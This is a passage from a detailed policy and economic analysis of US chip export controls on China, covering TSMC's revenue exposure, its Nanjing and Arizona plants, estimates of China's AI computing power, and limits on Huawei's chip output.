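Other customers quickly made up for the lost Chinese revenue. In the third quarter of 2020, China supplied 22% of TSMC's $12.1 billion revenue, or $2.7 billion. In the fourth quarter it supplied 6% of $12.7 billion, or less than $0.8 billion. Revenue from China fell by $1.9 billion, but revenue from everywhere else rose by almost $2.5 billion.

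This comparison makes the recovery look a little easier than it was, because Apple launched new iPhones that autumn with processors made on TSMC's new 5 nm process, and those orders would have raised fourth-quarter revenue anyway. But Huawei's troubles directly created some of the replacement demand. People who could no longer buy a new Huawei phone bought one from Apple, Xiaomi or Oppo instead, and TSMC made many of the processors in those phones too. The pandemic had also increased demand for computers, so other chip designers were waiting for capacity. In July 2020, when TSMC already expected to lose Huawei in September, it raised its growth forecast for the year to above 20%, and it went on to grow 31%.

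Revenue from China took longer to recover. It fell to about $5.7 billion in 2021, the first full year without Huawei, and passed its 2020 level in 2022. Huawei had also been one of the few companies willing to pay for TSMC's newest process as soon as it was ready, and losing it left TSMC more dependent on a small number of American customers. TSMC's ten largest customers supplied 78% of its revenue in 2025, up from 70% in 2023.

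### Revenue exposed to the November 2026 order halt

The latest restrictions affect many Chinese customers at once. Multiplying China's share of TSMC's revenue by the fraction of that revenue from chips at 16 nm and below gives a rough estimate of the share of revenue at stake in the halt that The Straits Times reported.

China accounted for 9% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. TSMC does not publish how much of its Chinese revenue comes from 20 nm and newer processes, but its overall sales give an upper estimate of 83%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, it earned 28% of its wafer revenue at 3 nm, 35% at 5 nm, 14% at 7 nm and 6% at 16 and 20 nm. Chinese customers probably buy more of the older processes, because many of them make chips for televisions, appliances and cars, but Chinese designers of phone processors, AI chips and bitcoin-mining chips need the newer ones. A range of 40% to 83% allows for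 both, though the lower figure is only a cautious guess.

- Low estimate: 9% × 40% = 3.6% of revenue
- High estimate: 9% × 83% = 7.5% of revenue

TSMC expects its dollar revenue to grow by about 44% in 2026, which would bring it to $176 billion. The exposed revenue would then be between $6.3 billion and $13.2 billion a year. If China's share has fallen to 7% as AI sales elsewhere have grown, both ends of that range would be just over a fifth lower.

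TSMC may not lose all of this business, because BIS may grant licences and other customers want much of the capacity. In October, a month before the rule, TSMC forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion. The midpoint is $6.6 billion higher than third-quarter revenue. That increase could more than cover the loss of a whole quarter of the exposed business, which would be worth $1.9 billion to $4.0 billion.

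The effect will vary by node. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in October that the company was converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips and moving capacity between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. If a Chinese customer cancels a 3 nm order, TSMC should have little trouble selling the wafers to someone else. TSMC will find a 16 nm line harder to refill, because the process is too old for leading AI processors. Morales' warning about smartphone, television and car chips is therefore relevant to TSMC as well as to its customers, since these orders may be the hardest to replace.

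### What Nvidia's Chinese sales are worth to TSMC

Nvidia overtook Apple as TSMC's largest customer in 2025 and accounted for 19% of its revenue, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2025 Overseas Split* (2026). That share was about $23 billion, or roughly 11% of Nvidia's own revenue of about $216 billion in a financial year that ended four weeks after TSMC's.

TSMC's share of the price of an H200 is probably smaller than the average. If a 4 nm wafer costs just under $20,000 and holds about 60 dies, each die costs a little over $300. Advanced packaging adds several hundred dollars. TSMC might receive around $1,000 for a chip that Nvidia sells for $27,000, or about 4%. The average is higher partly because Nvidia also buys gaming and networking chips, which it sells at lower profit margins, and orders wafers well before it sells the products.

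The following table applies both percentages to three amounts:

| Nvidia's sales to China | Nvidia's revenue | TSMC's share at 4% | TSMC's share at 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales that Nvidia said it lost between April and July 2025 | $10.5 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Licensed sales in the two quarters to October 2026 | Up to $3.3 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Jensen Huang's August 2025 estimate of Nvidia's yearly opportunity in China | $50 billion | $2.0 billion | $5.5 billion |

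The largest of these figures is about 3% of TSMC's expected revenue for 2026. TSMC's actual gain or loss is smaller, because Nvidia bore the cost of the unsold H20s in 2025 and TSMC used the H20 lines for other products. TSMC sells wafers and packaging, so it earns about the same from a wafer of H200 dies for Alibaba as from a wafer of Blackwell dies for Microsoft.

Banning or licensing Nvidia's sales makes little difference to TSMC while its production lines are full. Nvidia stands to gain or lose far more, because it keeps most of the price of each chip.

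### Why the total cost is hard to estimate

Calculating what the controls have cost TSMC requires knowing how much it would have earned without them, which depends heavily on whether its factories had spare capacity at the time.

In 2023, demand for phones and PCs was weak, TSMC's dollar revenue fell by 9%, and its 7 nm lines ran well below capacity, so a Chinese AI chip order that it refused that year was mostly lost revenue. That year, TSMC also began making the dies for Sophgo that ended up with Huawei. Sophgo's estimated $500 million in spending was only about 0.3% of TSMC's revenue for 2023 and 2024, but its orders used capacity that would otherwise have been idle. There is no evidence that TSMC ignored warning signs for this reason, though its spare capacity gave it less reason to turn away a large customer.

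By 2025, AI companies wanted more advanced chips than TSMC could make. In October of that year, TSMC's management expected AI to grow dramatically even if access to the Chinese market remained limited, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. The forecast has held up well. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing was about $32 billion in the third quarter of 2026, three times what it earned from that category in all of 2019. When TSMC refuses a Chinese order now, the main effect is that another customer gets its wafers sooner.

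However, this reasoning holds only if TSMC's capacity is fixed, which is true over a few months but not over several years. TSMC builds factories based on forecasts of demand, so it might have built more if it had expected to serve Huawei and every Chinese AI company. The revenue those factories would have earned is part of the cost of the controls. But equipment is already in short supply, which limits how much more TSMC could have built. It is spending $60 billion to $64 billion on expansion in 2026 and plans 13 advanced factories in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years.

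Some Chinese demand also reaches TSMC indirectly. When a Chinese company rents Nvidia processors in Indonesia because it cannot import them, TSMC has still made the processors, and it reports the revenue under North America. The share of TSMC's North American revenue that depends on such Chinese users is unknown.

The controls also restrict SMIC's access to equipment, which makes it much harder for SMIC to match TSMC's newest processes and helps TSMC keep its customers. But the controls encourage Chinese foundries to invest in older processes, for which they can still buy machines. TSMC warns in its 2025 annual report that growing capacity, especially in China, will challenge foundries elsewhere in mature technologies. TSMC depends less on those technologies each year. It earned 79% of its wafer revenue at 7 nm and below in the third quarter of 2026, up from 74% in 2025.

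The controls therefore probably cost TSMC most in the first year or so after it lost Huawei as a customer, and again during the slump of 2023. The evidence is not precise enough to support a single total for the whole period.

### The Nanjing plant

TSMC's factory in Nanjing has made 16 nm chips since 2018 and later added a 28 nm line. It accounts for about 3% of the company's capacity, according to Taiwan's economy ministry. TSMC also has an older plant in Shanghai. TrendForce, citing Mirror Media, puts the two plants' combined profit for 2025 at about NT$39.2 billion ($1.3 billion) and calls them the "real cash cows" among TSMC's overseas factories. That description is fair when they are compared with the new plants in the United States and Japan, but their profit was only 2.3% of TSMC's total. The Shanghai plant uses smaller, 8-inch wafers, which are suited to much older processes, so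 TrendForce's statement that both plants focus on 16 nm and 28 nm can only be true of Nanjing.

Since October 2022, American suppliers have needed a licence to send equipment to factories in China that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below. The rule covers foreign-owned factories, so it could have stopped TSMC's Nanjing factory from getting new machines and spare parts. The Biden administration gave TSMC a one-year authorisation and later made it indefinite. In May 2024 TSMC said the factory had become a "validated end user", which meant its suppliers did not need individual licences.

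The Trump administration withdrew this permission. In late August 2025 BIS announced that it would revoke the same status for Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories, and a few days later TSMC said that its Nanjing factory would lose the status on 31 December. BIS argued that the arrangement gave foreign chipmakers an advantage over American ones. It planned to grant licences for what existing factories needed to keep running, but not for equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology. It expected the Samsung and SK Hynix revocations to add 1,000 licence applications a year.

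On 1 January 2026 TSMC said that the Commerce Department had granted its Nanjing plant an annual licence, so suppliers again did not have to apply individually. The plant has therefore kept operating much as before, but its supply of American equipment now depends on the US government granting a licence each year. A refusal would not close the plant immediately, but output would suffer as machines wore out and American engineers stopped servicing them.

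The November 2026 rule created a second problem for TSMC's Nanjing plant. The equipment licence lets TSMC run the 16 nm line, but TSMC now needs a separate licence to deliver the resulting chips to a Chinese designer. The 28 nm line is safer because it falls outside the foundry rule.

### Arizona, from subsidies to tariffs

The US government also wants TSMC to make more chips in the United States, to reduce American dependence on factories in Taiwan, which China claims. This policy has a different purpose from the export controls and would make sense even if TSMC had no Chinese customers.

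TSMC has announced its investment in stages:

| Date | President | New commitment | Total announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Trump | One factory | $12 billion |
| December 2022 | Biden | A second factory | $40 billion |
| April 2024 | Biden | A third factory | Over $65 billion |
| March 2025 | Trump | Three more factories, two packaging plants and a research centre | $165 billion |

The first announcement came on 15 May 2020, the same day as the new export rule against Huawei. Some observers suspected that TSMC was trying to win goodwill in Washington, but the administration tightened the Huawei rule three months later.

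Biden relied mainly on subsidies. Under agreements signed in November 2024, TSMC's Arizona subsidiary could receive up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans under the CHIPS Act of 2022. The grants equaled about 10% of the project's $65 billion cost, and TSMC received the first $1.5 billion by the end of 2024. The act also created a 25% tax credit for chip factories, which could be worth considerably more than the grants.

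Trump preferred to threaten tariffs. He said in April 2025 that he had told TSMC it would pay a tax of up to 100% if it did not build in the United States. In August he threatened a 100% tariff on imported chips, with an exemption for companies building American factories. But he also kept the main subsidy, and in July signed a law that raised the tax credit to 35%.

The trade deal that the US and Taiwan announced in January 2026 formalized the threat by tying tariff relief to the capacity that chipmakers build in the United States. Taiwanese chipmakers would get relief from Section 232 tariffs, the kind that the United States imposed that month on H200-class chips. A company building a US factory may import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity free of these duties during construction, and up to 1.5 times its capacity once the factory is finished. The deal also cut the general tariff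 on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%.

For example, a company building a factory for 100,000 wafers a year could import the equivalent of 250,000 wafers duty-free during construction, but only 150,000 afterwards. To keep its allowance from shrinking, it would have to start another factory. In return, Taiwanese companies promised $250 billion of direct investment in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit guarantees.

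It is hard to say how much these policies influenced TSMC, because it also had commercial reasons to expand in Arizona. North American companies provide three-quarters of its revenue, and it says its customers value some "geographic flexibility". But TSMC announced the extra $100 billion in March 2025, when Trump was openly threatening tariffs and the CHIPS Act grants were already settled, so the tariff threat is more likely than the subsidies to have influenced the timing.

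The first Arizona factory has been making 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024, and the American business became profitable in 2025. TSMC originally planned for 20,000 wafers a month, which would be about 1.4% of its total capacity. The second factory is finished, and TSMC is installing equipment there and expects to begin volume production of 3 nm chips in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC started building the third factory in 2025, has bought more land near the site, and is looking at Texas. Wei told investors in October 2026 that TSMC was discussing using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, but that TSMC would have to operate any plant involved.

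Making chips abroad costs TSMC more than making them in Taiwan. TSMC expects its newer overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by almost two percentage points in 2026, or about $3.5 billion on revenue of $176 billion. It expects the reduction to reach three to four points over the next several years as more American factories start up. Arizona accounts for only part of these reductions, which include the effect of factories in other countries. The export controls do not require TSMC to build anywhere, so these reductions are not a cost of the controls. Despite the added expense, TSMC's gross margin rose to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, from 59.5% a year earlier.

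The two policies overlap in places. The CHIPS Act grants limit factory expansion in China and joint research with certain foreign organisations, so TSMC could have to repay money if it broke those limits at Nanjing. Taiwan negotiated its promises on export controls and its tariff relief in the same trade talks. Chips made in Arizona also fall under US export law because they are made in the United States. If TSMC sends a wafer from Phoenix to Taiwan for packaging, BIS can claim jurisdiction over it without a foreign direct product rule.

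### TSMC's risk disclosures and compliance costs

In its annual report for 2025, TSMC says export controls could prevent it from supplying a major customer or reduce that customer's demand. Delayed or refused licences could also keep it from getting equipment. If TSMC breaks the rules, the consequences could include penalties, lawsuits, suspended production, restrictions on sales and damage to its reputation. The company also considers the fragmentation of the technology industry a threat, partly because it could complicate compliance and lead to lost business.

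TSMC sounds much calmer in the same report's section on changes in government policy. It discusses climate rules and carbon fees in some detail, then says it does not expect other policy or regulatory changes to have a material effect on its operations or finances. This was a reasonable judgment about a company that had lost Huawei and kept growing. But TSMC published the report months before the November 2026 rule, so it does not reflect the company's view of the latest restrictions.

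TSMC does not publish what it spends on export control compliance. The administrative cost must be small for a company of its size, even with the extra customer checks since November 2026. If the paperwork under the January 2025 rule took a hundred times the 385 hours BIS predicted, and each hour cost $150, the total would be under $6 million a year. All of TSMC's operating expenses, including research, came to 7.8% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

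A sudden rule change can cost TSMC much more, because an advanced chip takes about three months to make and TSMC cannot sell one customer's design to another. In 2020 TSMC had about 120 days to finish its Huawei orders, but the shorter grace period of November 2026 did not help with wafers still in production.

TSMC's production costs are about a third of its selling price, and wafers on the line are on average about half finished. On those assumptions, the estimated $1.9 billion to $4.0 billion in exposed revenue per quarter suggests that TSMC could have had roughly $0.3 billion to $0.7 billion of unfinished Chinese orders, valued at cost, when the rule took effect. How much of this customers have to pay depends on their contracts with TSMC, which could still deliver some of the chips under licence.

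## How much computing power China obtains

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies could use AI chips equivalent to roughly three million Nvidia H100s, compared with about 14 million for the United States. The Chinese figure could easily be wrong by a million or more, because smugglers hide their sales and cloud companies don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers.

Researchers convert chips into "H100 equivalents" (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak speed, usually at 8 bits, by the H100's. An H200 counts as 1 H100e, an H20 as 0.15, Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.77 and Nvidia's B200 as about 2.5. The unit is essentially TPP on another scale, so it also leaves out memory and software.

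### Legal imports

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, estimates that China had legally bought chips equivalent to about 460,000 Nvidia H100s from American companies, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Most of these chips needed no licence when they were sold.

| Chip | Main period of sale | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
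| A800 | November 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | 2024 to 2025 | 32,500 | 21,500 |

This is the most reliable estimate because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. The A100 figure is the least certain because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide.

How the H20 compares with the H100 depends heavily on the measure used. In arithmetic speed, 1.5 million H20s equal 224,000 H100s, but in memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a trained model can generate answers, they equal about 1.8 million.

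Legal imports in 2026 were small. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were at most $3.3 billion in the two quarters to October, enough for about 120,000 H200s at $27,000 each, and many of those may still be in Hong Kong. The orders for three million RTX Pro 5500 cards could add much more. If the cards need no licence because their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800, each is equivalent to at most 0.3 H100s, and all three million to at most 900,000 H100s.

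### Smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate of smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and models. It estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate includes about 159,000 in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025.

Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. It first listed public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that: the alleged diversion of servers by Supermicro employees (141,000) and the chips allegedly missing from Megaspeed's data centres (111,000). Courts have not tested most of the allegations, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Epoch AI then discounted for false or overstated reports and assumed that the public cases were about a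 quarter of the total, which gave 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and got 700,000.

The first estimate depends most on the assumed share of smuggling that becomes public. Before any discount for false reports, the estimate would be 2.8 million H100e if the public cases were 10% of the total, and about 350,000 if they were 80%. Epoch AI based its assumption of 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling.

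Other estimates are lower, but they are not fully independent of each other. A CNAS (2025) report estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk reused that figure, added its own simulation for 2025 and got 452,000 H100e for the two years. It had raised its 2025 estimate by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, after the Supermicro charges became public, which shows how much a single new case can change the result.

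Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the same value per H100e as in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100e from Malaysia alone. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, used shipping documents to identify only 50 diverted shipments, worth $13.4 million, and considers this almost certainly an understatement.

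Nobody has published a comparable estimate for 2026. In March, prosecutors announced the arrest of a Supermicro co-founder (Fortune, 2026). The loss of a few large suppliers could have reduced the flow of chips to China.

### Computing rented abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that rented computing is the largest of the four channels, with a central estimate of about 1.03 million H100e and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate starts with known or reported clusters, mainly a ByteDance project with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and then applies a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals.

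*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a much wider range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower figure comes from reported deals. For the upper figure, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left 16 million. Subtracting the capacity that leading American AI labs use left 11 million, and further deductions left 9 million.

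The upper figure is the total that customers worldwide could rent, so China could reach it only by outbidding all the others. King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. But reporters tend to find large deals, so a lower bound based on their reports will miss many small ones.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this capacity for large training runs, because of the distance. That seems too pessimistic, since distance hardly slows training. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

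### Chinese chips

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese designers had supplied computing power equal to about 904,000 Nvidia H100 chips (H100e), with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei supplied about 700,000 H100e of this through 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910Cs. Alibaba's chip arm, T-Head, came next with 70,500 H100e.

TSMC may have made most of Huawei's share. These chips contain about 1.9 million processor dies, and TSMC made between two and three million for Sophgo. Even if a quarter of TSMC's dies failed in packaging, the upper estimates would leave enough for every Ascend in ChinaTalk's count. SMIC made some of the dies, but McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, also raises the possibility that it made few.

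Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 vary by a factor of four. In June 2025 the Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and SemiAnalysis expected 200,000 to 300,000 from Huawei. McGuire assumed 800,000, a deliberately aggressive figure. In September 2026 Epoch AI also estimated that Huawei had made 800,000. The early forecasts were probably too low because they underestimated how much foreign memory Huawei had.

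Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with computing power equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects half of Huawei's chips to be a version of the new Ascend 950 without high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### The total beside American supply

Replacing ChinaTalk's figure for smuggling with Epoch AI's gives this sum for the end of 2025:

| Channel | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
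| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,030,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese chips | 900,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Total | 3,050,000 | – |

ChinaTalk's own total is 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The ends of that range are close to the sums of the individual low and high estimates, so the range is probably too wide if the errors are independent.

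Epoch AI's import data suggest that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Out of 20 million H100e, the American share would be 14.4 million, almost five times the Chinese total. If the Chinese total excludes rented chips, some of which are in American data centres, the American share is about seven times as large. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100e in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

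Two checks support a Chinese total of this size. The three channels that put chips inside China add up to about two million H100e, which is 10% of 20 million and so matches the import data, although the periods differ slightly and the estimates share some sources. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at the end of 2025 at 1.59 million petaflops, or about 1.6 million H100s if officials measured it at 16 bits. ChinaTalk also estimated demand by adding up the computing power that Chinese companies would need for their models, and again got 2.8 million, but this is weaker evidence because the method involves even more guesswork.

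The total depends most on the assumption about rentals. It would be 2.7 million with King's lower figure and 11 million with the upper one. If the upper figure is excluded, rentals and smuggling matter about equally, because each could change the total by a little over a million within its 90% range.

The gap in new supply is wider in 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e, about 26 times Huawei's output. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom also shipped two million H100e of Google's AI processors in the third quarter, more than twice what Huawei was expected to make all year.

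### Why Huawei cannot make more

Huawei needs a processor die, memory and a package that joins them. American and allied controls affect each of these differently.

The restrictions on the die begin with lithography, the step in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Only ASML makes them, and it cannot sell them to China. SMIC therefore uses older machines with 193 nm light and splits the finest patterns across several exposures. Each extra exposure takes time and can be misaligned, which raises costs and lowers yield.

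SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should fit about 20% more than N+3, and Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the 5 nm class before 2030.

Defects lower the yield of large dies more than small ones. At a defect density that leaves 70% of dies working at 137 square millimetres, the size of a Huawei phone processor, only about 12% would work at 800 square millimetres. This is probably why Huawei gave the Ascend 950 two dies of about 400 square millimetres, while the 910C has two of 665. The 950 is slower than the 910C by its specifications, which McGuire takes as a sign that Huawei was struggling to make advanced chips in China.

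SMIC also needs tools that etch, deposit and inspect each layer, many of them American or Japanese. Controls on these tools have slowed its expansion but not stopped it. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

SMIC's advanced capacity should be plenty for Huawei's current AI chips. The roughly 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's forecast need 2.14 million dies. About 140 of these dies fit on a wafer, so even if only 20% of them worked, Huawei would need some 6,400 wafers a month, or about a tenth of that capacity. The rest has to cover phone processors and other companies' AI chips.

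SMIC's accounts are a poor guide to its advanced chip production. It ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and had record revenue of $3.19 billion, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). But advanced wafers would make up only about an eighth of its capacity, so these figures mainly reflect demand for older chips. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible, but that may be true only of older chips and not of AI processors.

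Memory was the tightest limit in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, before the US controls took effect. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stock was enough for at most about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

In October 2026, China's largest memory maker, CXMT, planned to start making HBM3E, the type of high-bandwidth memory used in the H200, within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to a Reuters report cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). CXMT would therefore get only about a third as much memory from the same number of wafers. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) attributes the decision to go ahead anyway to China's memory shortage.

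*China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November, although Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 may therefore be slightly high, because it includes 240,000 Ascend 950s with Chinese HBM. Without them, Huawei's forecast output would fall by about 120,000 H100e.

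Huawei has turned to cheaper memory for the other half of its chips. An Ascend 950 with this memory transfers 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the 910C. It is better suited to the first stage of running a model, when the chip processes the user's prompt, than to the second, when it generates the answer.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about one million H100e in 2028 with only Chinese HBM, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers could provide, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's 2028 output with only Chinese HBM would be about 3% of Nvidia's.

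Packaging is the least restricted step. China has large, experienced packaging companies and can still import most of the machines that bond one die to another. Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations, mainly by putting more silicon into each package. This makes each failure more expensive, because one bad connection can ruin several good dies and their memory. Huawei also plans to stack processor dies on top of each other, but not in an Ascend chip until 2030.

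Chinese firms can also work around weak chips by connecting more of them. Huawei links 384 Ascend chips in one system and has announced another with 8,192, compared with 72 processors in Nvidia's standard rack. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's largest known data centre, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Equipment and memory policy under each administration

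| Administration | Equipment | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, to January 2021 | Pressed the Netherlands to block EUV sales from 2019; listed SMIC in December 2020, with a near-ban on tools needed only for 10 nm and below | No HBM controls |
| Biden | Restricted tools and American engineers' work for advanced Chinese factories in October 2022; persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to add controls in 2023; covered more tools in December 2024 | Restricted tools for advanced memory in 2022 and HBM itself in December 2024 |
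| Trump, from January 2025 | Replaced foreign chipmakers' open-ended permissions for their Chinese factories with annual approvals | Kept the HBM controls, but allowed licensed sales of H200s, which contain HBM |

The first Trump administration's decision on EUV probably had the most lasting effect, because China has no substitute for the machines. The later controls left China more ways to buy equipment. The Japanese and Dutch rules came months after the American rules of October 2022, and Chinese factories bought machines in the meantime. In the first half of 2024, China accounted for about half of ASML's machine sales. The allies' rules still differ in places. Epoch AI notes that one type of etching tool for stacking memory is controlled if it comes from Lam Research but not if it comes from Tokyo Electron.

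### Supply before and after each change

China's legal supply of chips did not fall after the first controls in October 2022. Chinese companies bought A100s with the computing power of about 62,000 H100s in the two years or so before the controls, and A800s and H800s with the computing power of about 155,000 H100s in the year after. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 increased demand everywhere, so the controls may still have kept purchases below what they would have been. But the timing of the increase is consistent with a flaw in the rule, which let Nvidia sell a faster chip if its connection to other chips was slower.

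The October 2023 rule had a clearer effect. China's legal purchases rose only from about 13,000 to about 16,000 H100e a month, while supply elsewhere grew very quickly. By the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, excluding smuggled chips, and Epoch AI found that the share had been falling. But Chinese purchases rose sharply when measured by memory bandwidth, because of the H20.

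The April 2025 letter stopped H20 sales at once and clearly accounts for the lost sales over the next three months. Its effect is less clear from August, when licences were available and Beijing discouraged purchases. It is harder to explain why smuggling tripled from 2024 to 2025. Buyers had lost the H20, but Nvidia's much faster Blackwell chips also became widely available in 2025 and would have attracted smugglers anyway. Epoch AI's figures cannot be used to separate the two causes, because its model assumes that some dealers sold more during the H20 ban.

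Stockpiling delayed the effects of the foundry and memory measures by about a year. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024, and the HBM controls followed in December, but Huawei's output was high in 2025 because it had stocks of both dies and HBM. The effects appeared in 2026, when Huawei moved to smaller dies and put cheaper memory into half its chips. The 2025 figures alone therefore understate the effect of the controls.

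The easing of January 2026 had little effect at first, but in the quarter to October Nvidia's sales were equivalent to about 30,000 H200s a month. Measured in H100e, this was more than any earlier legal supply. The sales then stopped, although the American rule had not changed. McGuire had modelled the effect of exporting three million H200s in 2026. Actual sales were about 4% of that, mainly because of Chinese policy. There are no figures yet on the effect of the November 2026 rule on rented computing.

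### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which are American. He used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis. In October, Epoch AI had estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, as cited by the anonymous website *US vs China*, found that the top American and Chinese models differed by 2.7 percentage points, down from at least 17.5 in early 2023.

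These gaps look small for a fivefold difference in computing power, partly because training a single model takes only a small share of a country's chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations, completed in three months at 40% of peak speed, needs about 32,000 H100s, or about 1% of China's three million H100e. A few Chinese companies can therefore each carry out such a run if they concentrate their best chips in one place.

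A three-month lag also corresponds to a small gap in computing power. According to McGuire, the computing power used in the largest training runs grows 4.2 times a year, or about 1.4 times in three months. If nothing else differed, a lab that used 70% as much as the leader would be about three months behind. Chinese labs can use less because they learn from published research and avoid experiments that others have already found useless. They can also train their models on the answers of American models, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing in January 2025.

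The chip shortage has a greater effect on companies' ability to test new ideas and serve customers, both of which require computing power. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices and weaker demand for paid software in China probably explain part of this gap, but a company without spare chips cannot take on many more users. DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its main constraint.

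Benchmarks can also make the gap look smaller than it is. They compare released models, while American labs may be using better ones internally. And if two models both score close to the maximum on a test, it cannot show how much stronger one of them is on harder work.

Chinese labs also reached this position largely with foreign chips. Epoch AI found that over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. DeepSeek later tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. The three-month gap is therefore a poor guide to how close Chinese labs would stay if they had only Huawei's chips.

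## Arguments for denying chips and for selling them under conditions

Both sides of the American debate want the United States to keep a large lead over China in AI. They disagree about how selling chips to China affects that lead, and the second Trump administration has taken both positions. In July 2025, its AI Action Plan called for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries, but that same month the administration decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass later quoted that passage of the plan against the administration.

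Republicans in Congress are divided too. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored a bill to limit chip sales. ArcaMax reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared a post that blamed the bill partly on "Never Trumpers". Mast replied that Sacks was free to advise Trump to sell H200s, but that he himself advised against it.

### The case for denial

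China has plenty of engineers, data and electricity, so defenders of denial focus on its shortage of advanced chips. Pottinger (2026), a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Mast's committee in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* that this shortage is the main thing keeping China from overtaking the United States. He relied partly on Chinese sources, including Lin Junyang, a leading AI scientist at Alibaba. Four days earlier, Lin had said that a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of leading the world in AI within five years because of the gap in computing power.

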